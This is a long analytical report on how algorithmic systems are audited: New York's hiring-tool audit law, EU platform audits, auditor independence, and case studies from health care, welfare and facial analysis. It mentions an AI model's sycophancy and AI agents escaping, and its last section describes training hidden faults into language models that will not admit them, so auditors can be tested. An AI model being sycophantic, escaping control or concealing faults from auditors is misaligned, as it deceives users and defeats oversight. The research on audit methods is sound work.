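In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. The law leaves these applicants out of the calculation and requires only that the employer report their number. Employers are not allowed to estimate race from surnames and addresses, the way Meta did for its housing advertisements.

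To see how much the missing people could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme possibilities. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race, then the group's true selection rate must satisfy

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For example, if the tool selected 60 of a group's 200 known applicants, or 30 per cent, and the highest rate for any group is 32 per cent, the published impact ratio is 0.94. If the race of another 100 applicants is unknown, the group's rate could be anywhere from 20 to 53 per cent, and its ratio could be as low as 0.63. Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70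 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where every missing applicant belonged to the same group. When the researchers spread the missing applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

The rules also let auditors combine data from different jobs and employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that employment standards already look at the effect on each position, while the city's own example appears to merge everything. An invented employer with two vacancies shows what merging can hide:

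| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 200 of 400 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Manager | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 210 of 500 (42%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 1.00 |

Women do worse than men in both jobs but better in the combined figures, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor who followed the city's example would report that men were the disadvantaged group.

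Pooling data from several employers also makes it hard to learn anything about a particular one. A company may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data, or if it is using the tool for the first time and has no data to contribute. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audits JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses.

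If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standards for it. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. The law allowed one auditor to generate the applicants' scores with a random number function, which will give every large group much the same result however biased the tool is. It also allowed another to use data in which every group had the same selection rate.

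Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcement agency, that the agency publish them all in one place, and that old audits stay available. They also want each audit to identify the version of the tool and the dates of the data. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team has published its data and code, so anyone can check the counts. The proposals would save other researchers hundreds of hours and let them see whether a tool had improved. The proposals would do less about employers who decide that the law does not cover them.

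### How the city enforced its law

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the City Council that it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had also received few complaints, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know that a program has scored them.

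The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's general helpline with test complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

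The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 potential violations are unproven, but so large a difference suggests that the department's review was superficial. The companies were also easy to check, because the department took them from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and so all of them had already published an audit.

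The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to studying why so few people complain, looking for unreported violations, or fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had found. It said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak, because a department that relies on complaints will not see much evidence if its helpline misdirects them. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from it.

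Sources disagree on whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The city's new administration seems to share the Comptroller's view of the department's role. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Levine's priorities include automated decisions. More investigators could check employers' claims of exemption, but an employer that gives a score exactly as much weight as an interview will still be exempt.

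### The first European audits

Platforms published the first audits under Article 37 in late 2024, and there is much less research on them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four of the reports, including those by the accounting firms EY, on Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, on TikTok. The researchers chose platforms that recommend posts or videos because the Act requires these platforms to explain how they make recommendations and to offer a version that does not rely on profiling. They had only the public versions of the reports, which omit confidential material. A study of this kind can compare the auditors' methods, but it cannot measure how many violations the auditors missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

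*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) concentrates on two techniques, sampling and the legal analysis of content. Auditors need both to estimate how many illegal posts remain on a platform, because confirming that it has a removal procedure does not tell them. Someone has to draw posts at random and have lawyers classify them. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, and the 95 per cent confidence interval will run from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The auditor could tell a serious problem from a small one, but would need a much larger sample to detect a modest improvement since the previous year.

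A yearly audit could also easily miss a fault as brief as GPT-4o's five days of sycophancy. The European Commission can act without waiting for an audit. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, before the first audits were due, and fined the company two years later.

### When the audited company chooses the auditor

Under both laws, the audited company normally selects and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds serious faults may lose next year's contract to one who finds fewer. This can lower standards even if no auditor is corrupt, because lenient firms will keep more of their clients. The New York rules disqualify auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The rules evidently do not count the audit fee as a financial interest, since that would disqualify every paid auditor.

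The European rules are stricter. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. The fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But ten years is long enough for a contract to become valuable, and few firms are large enough to audit a platform with hundreds of millions of users. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest in the first round.

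The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance and so help to excuse the practices they should have exposed. One of its examples is the outside assessment of a company's privacy program that the FTC often requires when it settles a privacy case. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance during a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. These assessments compare a company's conduct with its own goals, which makes it easier to do well than in an audit against an outside standard.

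Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor of hiring tools declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit from this firm that recorded a failure. Employers may have withheld audits that did, but either way, a job seeker who reads only the published audits gets a false impression.

An auditor can still criticise the company that pays for the audit. In 2018 Facebook, as Meta was then called, commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the firm that later monitored Upstart. Their final report, in July 2020, criticised the company's handling of hate speech, false information about voting and posts by President Trump. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, though not all of them, and nobody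 could compel it to adopt any. The German Marshall Fund also cites this case as an example of the risk of audit-washing, but the audit itself seems to have been honest. The problem was that Facebook had no duty to respond to it, a duty that Article 37 imposes and Local Law 144 does not.

### Changing how auditors get their work

The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These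 auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The repeated measurements were probably important, and they would be easy to copy in New York. The city could charge each employer a fixed fee, assign an auditor from an approved list, and have a second auditor recalculate one audit in ten from the original data. That would add about a tenth to the cost of the auditors' work. Using a second auditor to check audits of European platforms would be harder, because two competent auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk to elections.

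Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can obtain a report on an online service from a "skilled person", either to investigate a possible violation or to understand the risks the service poses. The company pays, but Ofcom appoints or approves the expert, so the company cannot choose a lenient one. Unlike an annual audit, which takes place automatically, the report happens only if Ofcom decides it is necessary.

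*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concludes that audits are unlikely to make operators accountable without institutions to support them. It proposes accrediting auditors and setting up a board to oversee them. Accreditation mainly addresses competence. It would exclude an auditor who tests random numbers, but accredited firms would still have a reason to please their clients. An oversight board can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, which gives them a reason not to be lenient. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues) calls for a federal board of this kind for digital systems. The United States has had one for the auditors of listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

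*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts with deep access to confidential information verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels would help prevent audit-washing, because a company could not present a brief inspection as a thorough one. The six-day inquiry into OpenAI's escaped agents would probably rank near the bottom. If the White House accord's minimum standards specified a level, the six companies would know what kind of auditor to hire.

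### Examiners instead of contractors

A government can also employ the inspectors itself, as it does for banks. American bank examiners can see confidential records, return whenever they think it necessary and press a bank to correct a problem without first suing it. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise many American banks, asked each bank to have people independent of the developers validate the models it uses to make decisions. They also asked banks to monitor the models in use and compare their predictions with what happened. The bank pays for this testing and does most of it. The examiners review the tests, which requires far fewer public employees than repeating them would.

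Cohen and colleagues would extend this approach to digital companies, and would place supervisors permanently on site at "systemically important platforms". The supervisors would have three levels of access:

- They would have black-box access to any system, and the company would have to make their tests easier and could not try to evade them.
- To find the cause of a problem, they could demand code, training data, internal messages and the results of the company's own experiments.
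- For systems where mistakes could be disastrous, such as those that manage power grids, they could require the company to preserve everything needed to reproduce a result exactly.

They could also order a company to run an experiment. For example, if they suspected that a website's design tricked people into subscribing, they could have the company show different designs to different users and report the effect. This would deal with operators who avoid awkward evidence by never collecting it, a problem that Local Law 144 and Article 37 do little to prevent. However, the proposal is a preliminary concept paper, and by its own account exact reproduction would need a lot of storage, labour and computing power.

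Staffing is a more general difficulty. Placing twenty supervisors at each of twenty platforms would take 400 people and, at $250,000 each, cost $100 million a year. The platforms could afford a levy to cover this. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms already pay up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income for the Commission's supervision. It may be harder to find 400 people with the right skills, since the platforms want to hire them too. Cohen and colleagues therefore want the government to fund training.

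Supervisors, like the experts on a court's committee, can also grow too close to a company. Economists and lawyers call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Even without capture, supervisors who work on site may not act firmly. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses in the bank but had not made it correct them quickly enough. Rotating supervisors among companies and publishing how long each fault stays uncorrected would make such delays harder to overlook.

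### A commission for public agencies

Most of these proposals concern private companies, but state and local governments also use software to allocate benefits, inspect buildings and assign children to schools. Bunnell, in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, argues that each state or city should set up an independent Algorithmic Transparency Commission with the power to make rules, decide cases and enforce its decisions. A commission could examine vendors' code without exposing their trade secrets. Bunnell recognises that the commission would need protection from regulatory capture. A small city might have to hire its experts from the vendors, or might lose them to the vendors after a few years.

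New York has moved slowly towards this idea. A 2017 law required a review of the city's automated systems, but Bunnell says such measures have changed very little. In November 2025 the City Council unanimously passed a package of bills that City & State (2025) called at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own use of these tools. According to the New York City Council (2025), the package would create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, take public comments and order corrections. The office would also publish a list of the AI systems it had assessed before agencies began to use them.

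Any such office first has to find the systems. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit in August 2026 criticised the city for relying on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. This does not answer the criticism, because a growing list could still leave out tools that agencies would rather not discuss. Agencies can also overlook software they do not think of as AI, much as employers conclude that Local Law 144 does not cover theirs. But because the city pays its agencies' bills, it has contracts and invoices for them that it lacks for private employers. An office with access to these records could compare them with the agencies' lists and ask about every missing program.

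## What audits have caught and missed in deployed systems

Once an office has listed all its systems, someone still has to examine them, and past examinations have had mixed results. Outsiders have found serious faults in software that affected millions of people, in one case after it had run for eleven years. But an official reviewer accepted the calculations of a system that the government later admitted was unlawful.

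### Two hospital programs

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019) that one of the most widely used scores put black patients at a disadvantage.

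The researchers got unusually good access from a customer rather than the developer. A large academic hospital that used the score supplied records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The records contained the scores, the data used to calculate them, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs.

The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that level, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The software predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But American health care spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. An auditor who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers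 compared the scores with patients' health. They calculated that correcting it would raise the proportion of selected patients who were black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a score that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced one measure of the bias by 84 per cent. But this was an experiment, and it does not show how many hospitals later changed the score they used.

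The other program predicts sepsis. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of American hospitals, released it in 2018. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study, published in 2021, in which the university's researchers tested the program on nearly 40,000 stays at its hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured how reliably the program ranked patients who developed sepsis above those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

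The practical results were worse than that figure suggests. According to the NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung research institute, the program missed 1,709 (67 per cent) of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. Yet it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and the university's came from how each defined success. Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated it from the moment a doctor acted. The researchers used a clinical definition and gave the program no credit for alerts that came after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Singh's choice seems better, since an alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics.

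*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests at other hospitals gave results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and got 0.65. The program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A test at one hospital was therefore a poor guide to the program's results at another.

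Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. When the researchers set it to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

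The threshold needed to catch that 60 per cent ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's could get very different results. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the program saved lives.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Publishing the fault probably helped produce a better program, but it did not make every customer switch.

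### Facial analysis, tested twice

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had only black-box access to the facial analysis software they tested for *Gender Shades* (2018), which came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and recorded whether the software correctly identified each person as a man or a woman. The highest error rate among the three companies' programs was 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

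In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit with the same photographs and added software from Amazon and Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the results. The table shows the percentage of darker-skinned women whom each company's software misclassified.

| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
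| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the first audit released better software within about seven months. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming them publicly caused the improvement, and the high error rates at Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, are consistent with this. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The second test also reused the photographs from the first, so a company could have improved its results on those faces more than on others, which a fresh set of photographs would have shown.

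Objections to facial recognition continued after its accuracy improved, because software that recognises everyone equally well can also be used to track everyone. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended sales of its software to the police, a suspension it extended indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender. These decisions followed years of campaigning and the protests over the murder of George Floyd, so the audits were only partly responsible for them.

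### Complaints that came before audits

The Dutch education agency, DUO, pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a simple scoring rule to decide which of them to investigate for lying about their address. The rule gave more points to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. It did not use nationality or ethnic origin.

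In June 2023 the Dutch broadcaster NOS and two groups of investigative and education journalists reported that almost all the accused students represented by lawyers had a migration background. This was weak evidence on its own, because students who hire lawyers may differ from the rest, but it led the agency to suspend the rule. The consulting firm PwC then investigated for the government and found indirect discrimination, and the education minister apologised in March 2024. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, later used data on students' origins from the national statistics office and found that students with a non-European background had received high risk scores more often than others.

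An auditor who read DUO's rule would have seen three criteria that looked harmless. Measuring their effect required data on students' origins, which the statistics office could have supplied years earlier if asked. In November 2024 the government announced that it would refund more than 10,000 students, at a cost of about €61 million.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records and treated many discrepancies as fraud. It sent people questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could find them guilty if they didn't reply. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It accused about 40,000 people in two years.

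People who had lost money complained to lawyers, legal clinics and reporters, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that year. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and reversed about 93 per cent. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another case, after its supreme court ruled that people could seek damages.

A simple audit could have caught these errors. If the true error rate was 93 per cent, an examiner who checked ten random fraud findings against the files would have had a better than 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least five wrong. The agency could have done this in the first week, but nobody else could because only the agency had the files.

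### Systems that passed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how reviewers can approve a harmful system by testing the wrong thing. From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked better information, it assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work.

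The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on Australia's Robodebt scheme in April 2017. The report criticised how the department running the scheme treated people, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. They were accurate only in the sense that the software applied its rule correctly, and the rule had no basis in law, as the government conceded in 2019. By then it had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman about legal advice from 2014 that warned of the problem. A reviewer who used legal powers to obtain the department's files would have had a better chance of finding that advice.

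A company can also present a limited audit as evidence that its product has no problems. HireVue commissioned the consulting firm ORCAA to examine its hiring tests for graduates and other people early in their careers. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) report in *AI auditing* that HireVue decided the scope and that critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The audit provided too little information about the most disputed part of the company's software to settle the argument, though this does not prove that the tests ORCAA examined were harmful.

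### A test that stopped a system

Amsterdam avoided DUO's mistake in its own system, Smart Check, which scored welfare applications so that investigators could focus on those most likely to contain errors or fraud. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that tests before the pilot found Smart Check more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities.

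The city adjusted the training data to reduce this bias and tried the system on real applications in 2023. According to a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, Smart Check was now biased against Dutch nationals and women, wrongly flagging them more often. The city abandoned the system after the trial, in which it also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did and was no better at identifying the applications that deserved investigation.

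The tests on old data found one bias and the pilot found another, so the city needed both. The comparison with caseworkers was just as important because it showed that even an unbiased Smart Check would have been little use. Sania and colleagues studied six government and police systems in different countries, and Smart Check was the only one that officials formally dismantled after bias audits. Some applicants may have faced needless investigations during the pilot, but far fewer than if the city had found the fault after eleven years.

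### Medical devices after approval

Recalls provide a broader record than individual cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of those that use AI. Most reached the market by a route that does not require a new trial on patients. When a manufacturer later corrects or withdraws a device because of a fault, the FDA records a recall.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices with recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. That figure overstates the problem because a device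 can have several recalls, and only 3.4 per cent of the devices had one in their first year. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years, which is more troubling.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. Devices for which the FDA's summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This suggests that testing before approval prevents some faults, but a later study makes the link look weaker.

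Most of that difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. The type of device mattered more. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware, but 2.1 per cent of software-only products, so some recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

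The two studies' results cannot be added together, because both studies used the same FDA list. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* had already counted the same 43 recalled devices in 2025.

A recall shows that someone noticed a fault, so a device without one may be safe or may not have been examined closely. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, which could be a large omission. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9 per cent of FDA-approved radiology devices that used AI had received new software versions. Some of those updates presumably corrected errors that never appeared in the recall records.

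### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues studied what audits found and what changed as a result. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of selected journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and government bodies. Only some of the audits led to any visible change. Journalists had the most effect, and campaign groups often succeeded too, usually through the courts. The effects of academic audits were mostly unclear.

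ProPublica's work on COMPAS changed how researchers study similar systems. The Markup, a news site, reported on a formula for allocating livers that favoured rich patients in cities, and the formula was later dropped. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities. The British legal group Foxglove helped stop two government systems, one that set school-leavers' exam grades and one that sorted visa applications.

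Birhane and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. Successful auditors named a specific company or agency, asked for a specific change, and often worked with the people who had been harmed. Academics were more likely to measure a bias and publish the result without following up. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms used the word "accountability". It seemed to matter less whether an audit took place before or after launch, or whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company.

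This comparison is rough. The researchers chose two news organisations because they were prominent, and counted media coverage as an effect, which favours journalists. A reporter who investigates a system and finds nothing usually has no story, so unsuccessful investigations are missing. Consultants often keep their work confidential, so a company that fixed its software after a private audit would appear to have done nothing. Raji also co-wrote the review, which cites the two facial analysis audits in support of naming the target.

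The health-risk score is a partial exception to the rule about naming. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the developer in their article, but it cooperated with them anyway, although the press soon named it. The developer had a reason to cooperate because the researchers could show it how to improve its product. With MiDAS and Robodebt, by contrast, admitting the fault meant repaying large sums, and both governments resisted until they faced lawsuits.

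### How little gets examined

All the cases so far come from rich countries, where journalists, universities and courts have at least some capacity to investigate software. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, searched for independent audits and assessments of systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in the past ten years, and only ten to fifteen on a strict definition. They found no fully published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

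The authors work for Eticas, which carries out such audits, and they want development banks and charities to require and pay for more of them. They do not describe a systematic search, so they may have missed some reports, particularly in local languages. But even if they missed half, the total would be tiny compared with the number of systems.

The audits that do exist found serious problems. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a system that a Latin American government used to rank children by their risk of harm. Confidentiality terms prevent Eticas from naming the country. The system used 280 pieces of information about each of 3.9 million children, and every month it gave local offices in pilot areas a list of the children in the top 5 per cent for risk.

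Its developers had reported a score of 0.94 on the scale used for the sepsis program. That figure was correct but misleading. The system actually predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from the family. This happened to about 3 children in 1,000, and a high score is easier to achieve when nearly everyone is at low risk. At the alert threshold, the system caught 73 per cent of the children whom the authorities later separated. Among 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, including 219 of the roughly 300 who would be separated. It would miss the other 81, and more than 95 per cent of the children it flagged would not be separated.

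Eticas also found that the developers had chosen separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, although many abused children never come to the authorities' attention. Children from indigenous communities received higher scores than other children even though the model did not use indigenous status. The system also scored children aged 16 and 17 every month, an age group the developers had left out of both training and testing.

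Eticas delivered its audit report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on the recommendations, and they assume the system is still running. Their account, published six years later, is the only public evidence of the audit's findings.

A published audit can be useful even if nobody is obliged to act on it. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a program that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient's condition may be getting worse, for the Inter-American Development Bank, and the full report came out in 2021. Among patients aged 18 to 39, about 68 per cent of the men the program flagged died in hospital, compared with 39 per cent of the women. It was also more likely to miss women in that age group who were in danger. Any hospital that used the program could read this and watch its younger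 female patients more closely. The developer had supplied the sample, which was only 2,874 records from one hospital, so other hospitals would have needed to check their own results.

Courts have uncovered more than auditors who depend on permission. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups challenged a facial recognition system that the police could lawfully use only to look for fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, the authorities refused it access, and it could publish only its method and its human rights concerns.

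### Why these cases give no detection rate

The public record lacks the reliable figures needed to calculate what share of harmful systems audits catch. These are the number of harmful systems that auditors identified and the total number of harmful systems they examined, including those they wrongly passed.

Published audits can misrepresent how often auditors find harm, because people choose which audits to publish. Suppose that auditors examine 100 systems, 40 of which are harmful, and identify ten of the 40, a detection rate of 25 per cent. If academics and journalists control publication, they might publish nine of the ten audits that found harm and three of the 90 that did not, so 75 per cent of the published audits would report harm. If the companies control publication, they might release one of the ten and 45 of the 90, so about 2 per cent would report harm, although the auditors'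 detection rate is unchanged. The famous cases probably suffer from the first kind of selection, and audits of hiring software in New York, which employers can withhold, from the second.

Companies rarely share the results of their internal audits with outsiders, as Verma and colleagues note. Birhane and colleagues found one law firm that advertised its audits as "privileged and confidential". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether internal audits catch many faults before launch, miss many, or find faults that managers then ignore. If they do catch many, the public record makes auditing look less effective than it is.

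Undetected harms are harder still to count. People accused by MiDAS knew that they had lost money, and many knew that they had done nothing wrong. A black patient whose risk score was too low never heard from the extra-care programme, and would not have known to complain. Auditors and journalists usually start from complaints, so the record contains more of the harms that victims noticed, and a system can withhold help for years without attracting attention.

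Reports of harm do not show how often harm occurs either. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Of those reports, 16 per cent described actual harm, but nobody recorded how many patients the devices had served without incident.

A fault can also do no harm if someone corrects it in time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised staff at 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the patient's final record. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and the investigators attributed no serious injuries to the model. An auditor who counted bad recommendations would have reported a serious fault, while one who compared patients' health would have reported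 no measurable harm, so they would classify the same system differently when calculating a detection rate.

Examining the same systems twice gives a partial measure of what audits miss. New York State's Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at companies where New York City, enforcing its hiring law, had found one. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city caught at most 6 per cent of the problems. But the Comptroller's staff may have missed some too, and examiners who use similar methods tend to miss the same problems. A second examination can therefore show that the first missed something, but not how many problems both missed.

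## How often auditors find a fault known to be there

Researchers can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many faults there were to find, so they plant faults in a system and count how many the auditors find. By the 1970s, programmers were adding known bugs to a program and using the share a tester found to estimate how many real bugs remained. If a tester found 7 of 10 planted bugs and 14 others, the program probably had about 20 real bugs, of which six remained. But this assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are half as easy to find, the tester found only 35 per cent of them, and 26 remain.

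### Building and scoring the experiment

Most of the recent experiments use language models, because researchers can retrain a model to misbehave in one particular way. A well-designed experiment has these steps:

1. The organisers choose a fault and train it into a copy of a model.
2. They measure how often the model shows the fault when it should and when it should not. A medical model that recommends low doses for everyone, for example, is not biased against Asian patients.
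3. They make sure that the model does not simply admit to the fault when asked, which would make the auditors' job too easy.
4. They add some sound models, so that they can count false alarms.
5. They give the models to auditors who do not know which are faulty, and fix the auditors' access and time.
6. They score the answers by rules set in advance.

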